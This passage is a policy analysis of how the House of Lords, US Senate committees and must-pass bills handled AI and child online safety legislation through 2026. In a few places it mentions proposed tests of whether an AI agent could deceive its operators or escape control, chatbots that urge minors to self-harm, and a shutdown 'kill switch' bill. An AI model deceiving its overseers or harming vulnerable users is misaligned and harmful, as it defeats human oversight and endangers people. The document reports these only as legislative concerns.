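Party votes mattered too. The Conservatives supplied 170 of the 261 votes for Nash's amendment in January and claimed the victory. Kidron understood that Conservatives had a free vote on chatbots in March, and only 46 of them supported her on the issue in April. The main opposition party can keep a dispute going for months in the Lords, whereas a crossbencher has to find a new majority for each vote.

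Another vote on the 2017 data bill shows how much it can matter who would be harmed. The bill let the government restrict people's data rights where using them would interfere with immigration control. Liberal Democrat peers tried to delete this exemption and lost, according to Open Rights Group's *ORG policy update 15 December 2017* (2017). Like children, migrants are numerous and poorly organised, but the government wanted the exemption, and migrants had far less support than children, whom peers protected in the same bill.

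### Privacy and free expression

A platform has to know every user's age to keep out children. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) says many adults will not need a new check, for example because their account is more than 16 years old or has a credit card attached. Others may have to let software estimate their age from their face.

Baroness Fox, a non-affiliated peer, opposed the ban in the final debate. She worried about the privacy and anonymity of adults and older teenagers, and said some respondents to the consultation feared censorship would spread. She also asked why the government was consulting if it had promised to restrict under-16s whatever the answers were. The minister replied that the consultation had always been about how to act, not whether to act.

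Peers had raised the privacy problem years earlier, during the passage of the Digital Economy Act 2017, which provided for age checks on pornography. Lord Paddick proposed privacy safeguards with Liberal Democrat, Labour and crossbench support. According to Open Rights Group's *Government says privacy safeguards are not ‘necessary’ in Digital Economy Bill*, the government called them unnecessary and said the regulator's guidance would be enough.

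A ban also has drawbacks for teenagers. A petition against it, with 217,682 signatures, described social media as a lifeline and a supportive community for many young people. Ashton's 2017 warnings about lying and VPNs apply more strongly to a ban than to the design code, because a ban gives children a reason to pretend to be older or move to worse services, while the code improves the services they use. In January 2026 Liberal Democrats proposed restricting access according to the harm each service might do, but they lost by 191 votes to 67.

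Companies will therefore bear only part of the burden of this protection. The rest will fall on adults who have to prove their age and teenagers who lose their accounts. They are diffuse interests, as parents are, but nobody in the Lords represented them as persistently as Nash and Kidron represented parents.

Some supporters doubted that the new law would achieve much. Harding told the Lords that she feared her 15 years of work on child safety had been "safety theatre", meaning announcements that attract attention without changing the products children use.

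### Peers who wanted less caution

In a February 2024 report on large language models, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee said it thought the government's policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. It wanted ministers to do more to promote the opportunities, and warned that Britain might otherwise fall behind and depend on foreign technology companies. *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report* (Antoniou, 2024) lists support for innovation among the committee's priorities.

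The committee argued for lighter regulation, but it also asked for action on near-term risks to security and society and warned of a "real and growing" danger of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). Rules aimed at distant catastrophes can favour the few companies that can afford to comply. By the measure of caution used here, the committee's report is cautious in some respects but not in others. Two years later the same committee, with a different chair, called for strict disclosure of training data.

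Lord Holmes, a Conservative, introduced a bill for a general law on AI in November 2023. It would have created an authority to coordinate regulators and required companies that develop or use AI to appoint an officer responsible for it. The Lords passed the bill on 10 May 2024, and Labour, then in opposition, welcomed its principles. A general election called later that month prevented it from passing the Commons.

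Holmes reintroduced the same text in March 2025, when Labour was in government. Whittaker noted in *AI Regulations for the UK?* that relatively few private members' bills from the Lords become law, and this one got no further than its first reading. The successful amendments on children's safety had all been part of bills that the government needed to pass, but Holmes's was a separate bill that ministers could ignore without consequence. He was still calling for an AI law in June 2026. When peers asked about AI legislation the following month, a minister pointed them to a planned "regulation for growth Bill", according to the Lords proceedings of 16 July 2026.

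## How US Senate committees hold back or shape AI bills

In June 2026 the Kids Online Safety Act had 73 co-sponsors in the US Senate, 13 more than the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. The bill would require social media companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors. But neither a committee nor the full Senate had taken it up, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

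In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron could put her amendments to a vote whenever a suitable bill came along. An American senator with a new bill usually has to persuade a committee chair and then the majority leader.

### From referral to a floor vote

The Senate's presiding officer sends each new bill to the committee responsible for its main subject, so its drafters can influence where it goes. A bill that creates a crime normally goes to the Judiciary Committee, while one that gives the Commerce Department new powers normally goes to the Commerce Committee.

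If the chair will not take up a bill, a majority of the committee's members can call a meeting themselves under Senate rules. But the chair's party has most of the seats, so at least one member of that party would have to publicly defy the chair. A chair can also use the position to promote a cause. On 30 September 2026 Josh Hawley, a Republican who disagrees with much of his party about AI, called for new rules at a hearing he was chairing. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he was planning a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents.

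A bill that leaves committee joins a long list, and the majority leader usually decides which bills on it the Senate takes up. If any senator resists, the leader needs 60 votes to end debate on whether to consider the bill, and then normally 60 votes again to end debate on the bill itself. Each vote comes two days after senators ask for it, and up to 30 more hours of debate can follow. A contested bill can therefore occupy the Senate for a week or more, even if it has enough support to pass.

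The Senate can avoid all of this by unanimous consent, which it used in February 2025 to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Its main sponsors were Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and it became law that May.

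Few AI bills get that far. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute that tracks AI bills in Congress, counted more than 120 in September 2024. That Congress ended four months later without passing a general law on AI. The Commerce Committee had approved a bill on AI innovation and accountability from Klobuchar and John Thune, a Republican, but the full Senate never voted on it. An earlier version of the Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 as part of a package, but the House let it expire.

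A count of failed bills exaggerates how much committees block, because many senators introduce bills to publicise an idea and several of the 120 overlapped. The fate of a bill with a powerful sponsor is better evidence. In 2026 Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating a new bill on catastrophic risks from AI with Cruz and Klobuchar.

### The talks between Cruz and Klobuchar

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 10 September 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Public alarm was growing. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and warned that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by 2030. Leaders of several large AI companies then called for slower development, and AI-related shares fell around the world.

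Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, described the proposals under discussion, based on conversations with a Senate aide and lobbyists:

- The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, known as a duty of care.
- The secretary could send government auditors to test a company's products.
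- Federal courts would have a role if the government wanted to block the release of a model it considered unsafe.
- States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

A duty of care lets a company choose its own precautions but requires it to defend them if challenged. This suits a technology that changes quickly, because Congress does not have to specify each test in advance. But the duty's effect depends on what counts as "reasonable", and Rozen could not find out how the negotiators would define it. The negotiators were also still discussing how much power the government should have to stop a release.

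By 11 September, senators' disagreements over how far the bill should go were public, as Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. One critic was Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, who had given feedback but was not part of the negotiations. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), she opposed a light-touch approach and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

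The two sides found it hard to reach a deal partly because the states could go on regulating AI if the talks failed. Democrats who were reasonably content with state laws had no reason to give them up for a vague federal duty. Republicans who wanted a single national rule had little reason to accept federal oversight without one. The obvious bargain was to override state laws in return for a strong federal standard, but it required each side to accept the part it liked least.

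Republicans could not pass a bill alone. Even if all 53 of their senators agreed, they needed seven Democrats to end a filibuster, and Cruz had made his committee's markup depend on a bipartisan agreement. Rozen also reported that President Trump had suggested he would not sign new rules for AI companies. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each house, which gave everyone less reason to accept a painful compromise.

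Thune told reporters on 15 September that he thought the bill took the right approach but was unsure whether it would get any traction. His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect any AI proposal to get a vote, citing the tight timetable and other priorities. Two weeks later, the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and January, adding, "I'm frustrated by that."

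An approaching election can be a reason to wait. Cantwell stood to become the committee's chair if the Democrats won, so the Democrats might have expected better terms in January. The negotiators' public statements do not show that this motive was decisive, and Klobuchar said in mid-September that she was still working towards an agreement.

### Warner's bill and Cruz's objection

On 29 September, the day that news of the stall appeared, Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent. The bill was so new that it had no number. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its main provisions. An AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of the most advanced models would have to

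- give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before releasing it;
- put a safety plan in place; and
- report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

A company that wanted to release a model on 1 March 2027 would therefore have to let the board see it by 15 January. The board would have six weeks to look for dangerous abilities before the public could use the model, though the delay might hurt a company in a close race with its rivals.

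Warner called the bill "as pared down as possible". He argued that if Congress failed on safety, it might also miss its chance to deal with jobs, liability and national security. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, argued for mandatory rules. He said AI companies were approaching the largest stock market flotations in history, and he doubted they would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Andy Kim, another Democrat, cited safety incidents that AI companies had disclosed in recent weeks.

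Cruz objected, which was enough to stop the bill. He said he shared the concerns about safety but that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with what he called a growing patchwork of state laws, and he described AI as a race with China. He said Congress should not legislate hastily "or in a closed manner".

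Cruz's procedural objection was reasonable, because unanimous consent would have created a new regulator without a hearing or any amendments. A board that can set binding standards might make mistakes that a markup would have caught. But Cruz chaired the committee that could have held the markup, and he was conducting his own negotiations in private, without the committee's senior Democrat.

Cruz's preference for judges reflects a disagreement about who should have to act first. If the government must persuade a court before it can block a model, an overcautious official can do less damage, and the company gets a hearing. But this process would be slower, because a judge would have to assess technical evidence, perhaps in secret, while the company waited to release the model or had already released it. Under Warner's bill, the board would at least have seen the model before its release.

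Warner must have known that his request would probably fail, because many Republicans opposed new regulation. But it took almost no floor time, and it forced an opponent to state his reasons in public, which a bill waiting in committee does not do. The failed request is little evidence of how the Senate would have voted, because Cruz could have objected whether or not a majority agreed with him.

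### Other proposals for advanced models

Warner's bill was one of several competing plans. On the same day as his request, Hawley wrote in the *Washington Post* that developers should have to submit models for national security testing before release, so the dispute did not simply follow party lines. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already been pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill.

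| Proposal in autumn 2026 | Main backers | Government body involved | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft under negotiation in the Senate | Thune and Cruz (Republicans), Klobuchar (Democrat) | Commerce Department and federal courts | Impose a duty of care and override some state laws |
| AI Safety Board bill | Warner and Schatz (Democrats) | New board in the Commerce Department | Set binding standards and require access before release |
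| Federal testing bill | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Energy Department | Test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control |
| Framework of principles | Cantwell (Democrat) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Set standards, with continuous testing and independent audits |
| House bill on safety frameworks | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Commerce Department | Make developers publish safety frameworks and override state laws on AI development for three years |
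| House "kill switch" bill | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Department of Homeland Security | Require a means of shutting models down and let the department order it |

Most of these plans involve testing models or publishing information about their risks, but they differ over who should be in charge. This affects the committees because a testing programme in the Energy Department and a board in the Commerce Department could give different chairs a claim to oversee AI.

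Cantwell published her framework on 7 October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that NIST, a standards agency within the Commerce Department, would write the rules, and that government and outside experts would test models against them. A committee aide said national security specialists might test whether a model could help design a biological weapon, while an outside group might test whether an AI agent could deceive its operators. Earlier in 2026 Cantwell had co-sponsored a Republican's bill for voluntary testing standards, so her position became considerably stricter within the year. The framework had no legislative text and left the penalties for later negotiation.

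By 4 December members of Congress had made three major proposals on advanced AI, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). One was a revised bill from Trahan. None of the three met the condition Cruz had insisted on in September, that a bill override stronger state laws.

### Bills on children and deepfakes

Senate committees approved several other AI bills in 2026, some of them unanimously. On 30 April the Judiciary Committee voted 22 to 0 for Hawley's GUARD Act, while parents whose children had died or harmed themselves after using chatbots watched. Senator Hawley's office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) summarises the bill. It would

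- ban AI companions for minors;
- create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves or others; and
- make chatbots tell users that they are not human and have no professional qualifications.

Hawley told Fox News, in *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, that industry had mounted a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign" against the bill. He had an interest in presenting the vote as a victory over powerful opponents, but if his account is right, the companies did not win over a single committee member. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups, which had no commercial interest, also objected because they considered the wording too broad. The ban on AI companions for minors raises the same privacy problem as the British age limit for social media.

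The committee vote sent the bill to the Senate floor. Katie Britt, a Republican sponsor, asked the leaders of both parties to help it pass quickly, according to her office's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Her appeal reflects how little a committee can do at this point. Even a unanimous committee cannot make the majority leader schedule a vote.

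In June the same committee approved the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a property right in their own voice and appearance. Platforms would have to remove unauthorised AI replicas, and those that made no good-faith effort to do so would face penalties of up to $750,000 per replica. Parody, news and documentaries would be exempt.

The committee improved the bill with an amendment that limits liability when a deepfake happens to resemble someone who is not famous. Without that change, a film studio that invented a face might have had to pay a stranger who looked like it. Alex Padilla, a Democrat, said the bill had improved substantially but needed more work. Cruz and two other Republicans on the committee also raised concerns, and one of them, Mike Lee, warned that the bill might discourage lawful speech. They still let it pass by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member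 voted.

The technology industry was divided. NetChoice, a trade group, argued that platforms would remove lawful material to avoid penalties, while TikTok and Google's YouTube supported the bill. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported it, with more than 16,000 signatures on an open letter. As in the British copyright dispute, individual performers and a well-organised creative industry were on the same side. The bill would also protect music labels that have contracts with recording artists.

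The Kids Online Safety Act finally got its markup on 5 August, when Cruz's committee unanimously approved it along with other bills on children's safety, according to Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*. The package would also require AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to add privacy safeguards and offer "family accounts", through which parents could manage their children's use of chatbots.

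| Measure | Senate committee | Committee vote in 2026 | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Judiciary | 22 to 0 on 30 April | Overly broad wording |
| NO FAKES Act | Judiciary | Voice vote on 18 June | Risk to lawful speech |
| Children's online safety package | Commerce | Unanimous on 5 August | House members prefer their own version |
| Draft on catastrophic risks | Commerce | None before the election | No agreement on federal powers or state laws |

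Cruz chaired both the committee that passed the children's package and the one that failed to mark up the bill on catastrophic risks, so his general attitude to regulation cannot explain the difference. On children's safety, senators could meet victims, and the bills set specific requirements for companies, such as a ban on companion chatbots for minors. The bill on catastrophic risks would have created a new form of government control over unreleased products to prevent disasters that had not yet happened.

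The House is a further obstacle. In June it passed its own children's safety bill without the legal duty to exercise reasonable care that senators wanted. The Senate committee was more cautious than the House, which was easier on companies. The vote on the state-law moratorium followed the same pattern.

### The dispute over a new AI committee

The Democrats' election victory in November reopened the question of which committee should handle AI. Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat from New Mexico, had already called in September for a bipartisan select committee, a special panel for one subject (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). He argued that Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep up with the technology.

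John Hickenlooper of Colorado took up the idea on 19 November in a letter to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, and Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Schumer to become majority leader. In the letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), he wrote that the Senate was acting too slowly and proposed a select committee with the "power and resources" to keep pace with AI. He said it would complement the existing committees and keep attention on AI.

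*Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen preferred a joint committee, with members from both houses of Congress, to examine AI's many effects and develop bipartisan bills. He complained that the Senate "moves like a glacier" and promised to move existing AI bills through it. He also promised to give the permanent standing committees a stronger role in overseeing the AI industry. Among other rules, he wanted mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies.

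Both men tried to reassure the standing committees, whose leaders have the most to lose because a chair who controls AI bills can hold hearings, attract attention and demand changes. Schumer's spokesperson answered that Schumer had spent months working with the incoming committee chairs and other Democrats on an AI agenda for January. In 2023 Schumer had tried a different approach, inviting senators to private forums on AI with executives, academics and campaigners. The resulting 2024 roadmap set out priorities but left committees to write the bills.

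A new committee's effect would depend mostly on whether it could send bills to the floor. The Senate's Select Committee on Intelligence has that power. Joint committees usually do not, although the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did between 1946 and 1977. An AI committee without that power could build expertise and recommend bills, but Commerce or Judiciary could ignore its advice. A committee that took over all AI bills would provoke a fight with other committees over jurisdiction in almost every policy area, since AI now affects hiring, medicine, copyright and defence.

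A third design, in which the new committee shared each bill with the old ones, might make matters worse, because it would add another veto point to a process that critics think already has too many. The extra stage could still be worthwhile if members who understood the technology resolved disputes that now stop bills. But senators in the September talks disagreed about state laws and federal power, and understanding AI better would not necessarily have settled either question.

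The leadership contest made it harder to take power from the committee chairs. Giella cites a late-November count of Democratic senators in which 16 backed Schumer, six backed Van Hollen, three opposed Schumer without naming a choice, and about 31 were undecided. Any candidate who promised to remove AI from the standing committees risked losing the votes of the senators in line to chair them.

Under the new Democratic majority, Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee and could hold a markup of a strict AI bill without Cruz's consent, but she could not get it through the Senate with Democratic votes alone. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats. Even with 56, they would need four Republicans to end a filibuster, and President Trump could veto whatever they passed.

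### Industry pressure and ordinary disagreement

When a committee does nothing, the companies it might have regulated often benefit, and critics may suspect them of causing the inaction. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues explored this suspicion by interviewing 17 experts on US AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others.

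Fifteen of the 17 described agenda-setting, where companies influence which problems policymakers consider and how they think about them. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. Agenda-setting matters especially in a committee, because a company that persuades the chair to focus on China or on conflicting state laws may never need to oppose a particular safety bill.

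These interviews record what experts believed in 2024 and do not measure the effect of lobbying on any bill. Companies' public positions have also changed. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that by September 2026 some of the industry's leaders were asking for regulation that politicians refused to provide. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Commerce Committee talks. A company may support talks because it expects a mild federal law that would override stricter state laws.

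Disagreement seems to be the main reason the Cruz and Klobuchar talks stalled. The Senate's majority leader and the committee chair both said they wanted a bill, a prominent company supported the effort, and the parties had differed for years on the unresolved questions. The stall spared companies new federal duties, but it also left state laws in place instead of the single national standard that many of them wanted.

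Cruz's objection to Warner's bill is more ambiguous. His demand to override state laws matched a long-standing request from large technology companies, and the bill's failure spared them a regulator with binding powers. On the day he objected, their executives were at the White House signing voluntary commitments. The companies had a motive to ask Cruz to object, but there is no evidence that any of them did. He had favoured light regulation for years and might have objected without hearing from them.

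Delay after a committee approves a bill deserves more suspicion. A unanimous vote, such as the one for the GUARD Act, suggests that disagreement between the parties is not the cause, and Hawley says the companies fought that bill. Lack of floor time or worries about speech and privacy could be innocent explanations, but they become less convincing the longer a bill waits with far more than 60 declared supporters, as the Kids Online Safety Act did before its markup.

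## Blocking state AI laws through must-pass bills in Congress

Few AI bills get their own floor time, so their sponsors often try to attach them to a bill that Congress can hardly refuse to pass. In 2025, Republicans twice tried this method to stop states from regulating AI. Both attempts failed, but by December 2026 members of both parties were close to using the same method to restrict sales of AI chips to China.

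### Two bills that Congress has to pass

Budget reconciliation is a special procedure for changing taxes, spending and the federal debt limit. Congress first tells its committees how much to spend or save, then combines their proposals into one bill. The Senate limits debate on that bill, which rules out a filibuster. When the debate ends, senators can propose any number of amendments and vote on them one after another, in a session called a vote-a-rama.

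The Senate limits what a reconciliation bill may contain, because otherwise a majority party could pass most of its programme this way. The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, prohibits clauses that have no effect on the budget, or whose effect on it is merely incidental to some other purpose. Any senator can object to such a clause, and keeping it then takes 60 votes. The parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, advises the Senate on which clauses break the rule. Senators could ignore the advice but seldom do, since the other party could do the same when it next has a majority.

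The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy for the armed forces. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The Byrd rule does not apply to the NDAA, so members try to add many other kinds of measures to it. Axios' *The tech provisions in the Senate NDAA amendment package* (2024) called the NDAA one of the only ways left to pass technology policy before that Congress ended. Senators had just released a package of 93 amendments, one of which would have created a centre for AI-enabled weapons.

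| | Budget reconciliation | Annual defence bill |
|---|---|---|
| Votes normally needed in the Senate | Simple majority | 60 to end debate |
| Limit on subjects | Byrd rule | Whatever the negotiators will accept |
| Can senators remove a single clause? | Yes, in the vote-a-rama | Rarely, once negotiators have settled the final text |

Reconciliation lets the majority party pass a bill without the minority's support, but senators can force a separate vote on any clause. A clause is safer in the defence bill once it is in the final text, because leaders of the two houses usually negotiate that text in private and present it as a package, much as in a trilogue. But the minority party can usually block the package in the Senate, so an added clause needs support from both parties.

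### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

The moratorium the House passed in May 2025 was a simple ban with little connection to the federal budget, so it was unlikely to survive the Byrd rule. Cruz, who had promoted the idea at a Commerce Committee hearing that month, needed to tie it to federal money.

His committee released its version on 5 June. States would have to leave AI unregulated for ten years to qualify for certain funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. According to Inside Privacy, the committee also renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause".

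Accounts differ on how much money states stood to lose. StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* reports that Cruz first tied the condition to the programme's entire $42 billion, then offered states a new $500 million fund instead after the parliamentarian asked for a rewrite. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that the original June text was already limited to the $500 million, and that the committee only had to make clear that the rest of the money was not at risk.

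Cantwell said the revised wording of 25 June still held the full $42 billion hostage. The Senate Commerce Committee's Republican majority called the same plan an "optional $500 million state AI program" in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*.

Split evenly among 50 states, $500 million would be $10 million each and $42 billion would be $840 million each. California could give up $10 million to keep its AI laws, but a poor rural state might change almost any law for $840 million. If the Republicans were right about the text, the plan might have left the strictest state laws in force. It could then hardly have fulfilled the promise by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to end "the chaos of 50 different state laws".

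The parliamentarian approved the revised text, as she had an earlier one, and Cruz declared the issue settled. Her approval meant the moratorium could stay in the bill without 60 votes, Axios explained. But opponents could remove it with a simple majority. Even with all 47 Democrats, they needed four Republicans, because an amendment fails on a tie. Marsha Blackburn, Susan Collins and Rand Paul had objected to the moratorium, so opponents were one vote short even if none of them changed their mind.

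The Byrd rule not only affected whether the Senate could consider the moratorium but also led Cruz to replace a ban covering every state with a condition that a state could refuse. That condition turned some Republicans against the plan who might have accepted limits on AI laws but did not want to risk their states' broadband grants.

### The compromise that lasted a day

On the last weekend of June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a weaker version. It cut the moratorium to five years and let states keep enforcing "generally applicable" laws on subjects such as deceptive business practices, children's online safety and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. Blackburn represents Tennessee, where the country music industry had campaigned for the ELVIS Act, a state law against using AI to copy an artist's voice without consent.

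The exemption covered only laws that dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". If a state required every chatbot company to check its users' ages, a company could argue that the checks were disproportionately expensive, and the state would have to defend its law or risk losing the money. The Institute for Law and AI warned that the wording would cause lawsuits and might fail to protect the laws that Blackburn cared about. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the moratorium, thought the exemption made those laws safer than the earlier text did.

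Blackburn withdrew her support late on Monday 30 June. She said the clause could allow large technology companies to keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should pass its own protections before blocking the states' protections. That night she joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole moratorium. According to *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025), Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if she had not changed her mind. He also said President Trump had called it a terrific agreement.

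The Senate voted to remove the moratorium during a 27-hour vote-a-rama, after 4 a.m. on Tuesday. Cruz had withdrawn the compromise and suggested accepting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, but she asked for a recorded vote, according to Axios. Cruz then voted for the amendment. Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider budget bill and had just announced he would not seek re-election, was the only senator to vote against it.

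The Commerce Committee tried to suspend state limits on AI, but the full Senate kept them. The committee had never voted on the text, so Cruz could draft it without testing whether even his own members would support it. The first test came when the whole Senate was free to amend the bill. A rule against amendments would have forced senators to accept the moratorium or reject the entire budget.

The pressure to pass the budget then worked against the moratorium's supporters. If the House had insisted on restoring the moratorium in July, it would have delayed the tax cuts that most Republicans wanted.

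### Why the moratorium lost

A majority of Republican governors, 17 in all, wrote to Congress against the moratorium. So did 40 state attorneys general, who called the plan "irresponsible", and more than 260 state legislators from all 50 states. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and a former Trump press secretary, led the governors, which made it hard to dismiss the opposition as a Democratic campaign.

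Paul's concern was states' rights. He objected to federal overreach and thought states should be able to experiment with AI rules. A senator with that view might also oppose a strict federal AI law.

Child safety better explains Blackburn's decision, which proved critical. Parents whose children had died after harm online also wrote to senators. One of them, Megan Garcia, who later visited the British Parliament before the Lords voted on chatbots, said the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with impunity". Blackburn also had to consider Tennessee's musicians, and the compromise named both children and musicians. By the end, she objected that the exemptions might not work.

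Concern about losing broadband money explains part of the early Republican opposition but less of the plan's eventual defeat. By the last weekend, Cruz's side was offering to put only $500 million at risk, and the plan still failed. Some senators may have doubted that the text limited the risk to that amount, since Cantwell was telling them that the whole programme was still at risk.

None of this explains a margin of 98 votes. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said the moratorium had looked as if it might survive only hours earlier. Once Blackburn left and Cruz offered to give in, senators could no longer save it by voting for it, and opponents could easily have used a recorded vote in its favour against them at the next election. The clearest sign of this is that Cruz himself voted against the moratorium, although he still wanted federal law to override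 state AI laws (preemption) and made that a condition for other bills in 2026. The 99 to 1 result is good evidence that the moratorium had become politically toxic that night, but it greatly overstates how many senators opposed preemption.

Cruz blamed "outside interests" for the collapse. He said that China, California's Democratic governor, a teachers' union leader and others hated the moratorium, but he did not mention the Republican governors.

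### The case for a single set of rules

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Cruz's hearing in May that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". Reason put the number of state AI laws at nearly 100, with almost 1,000 more proposed. Many of those proposals would never become law, but a company operating nationally has to track them all in case they do.

Much of this cost is the same for a company of any size. A start-up with six employees has to work out what Colorado means by a "high-risk" system, just as Microsoft does, but without a legal department. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, said varying state rules had become a complete barrier for companies with very small budgets. The US Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument about small businesses that merely use AI.

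There is also a democratic argument for federal rules. If a large state such as California sets a strict standard, a company may apply it everywhere instead of building a separate product for that state. Texans would then use AI designed to meet rules made by legislators they cannot vote out. The Club for Growth, a conservative group, named California and Colorado as states that should not be allowed to "regulate AI to death".

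These are good arguments for a national law, but the moratorium did not contain one. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute defended it as a pause that would give Congress the best chance to write consistent, evidence-based rules. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology replied that he might accept preemption with a substantial federal standard, but that removing state rules on the promise of a future law was "completely unreasonable". The pause would also have made a federal law harder to pass, because the state laws gave companies a reason to want Congress to act. With those laws blocked for ten years, companies content with no regulation would have had little reason to negotiate.

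Retailers, manufacturers and technology associations endorsed the moratorium, so its support extended beyond a few AI companies. Their statements show what industry wanted, but not whether it persuaded Cruz. If industry did lead the committee to act, it did not sway the full Senate once the proposal became widely known.

### Later attempts to override state laws

Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised after the vote to keep working for preemption. By November 2025 Republicans were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. This time their leaders hoped to add it to the defence bill.

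That avoided the Byrd rule but required Democratic votes in the Senate, and the proposal still offered Democrats no strong federal standard in return. Negotiators left it out of the final text, which the Senate passed on 17 December, according to Sen. Tim Scott's office (*Sen. Tim Scott Secures Defense Wins for South Carolina in NDAA*, 2025). Unlike in July, there was no separate public vote, so it is harder to say which objections were decisive.

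Meanwhile, on 11 December, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a bill that would override many of them. It also revived Cruz's idea by directing the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration would still have to win in court, persuade the states or go back to Congress.

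The next serious proposal was a 269-page draft bill published in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It combined preemption with federal safety duties for the largest developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the bill would override only state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, and only for three years. States could still regulate how people and companies use AI.

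The draft would therefore allow a state law on employers' use of AI to choose job applicants but block a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. It would also replace the laws on advanced AI safety in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office called this "federalizing" the laws and said that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards.

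| Proposal | Length | State laws affected | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | 10 years | Most AI regulation | None |
| Commerce Committee text, June 2025 | 10 years | AI regulation in states that wanted the money | None |
| Cruz and Blackburn's compromise, June 2025 | 5 years | The same, with wider exemptions | None |
| House draft, June 2026 | 3 years | Laws on developing AI models | Safety duties for large developers |

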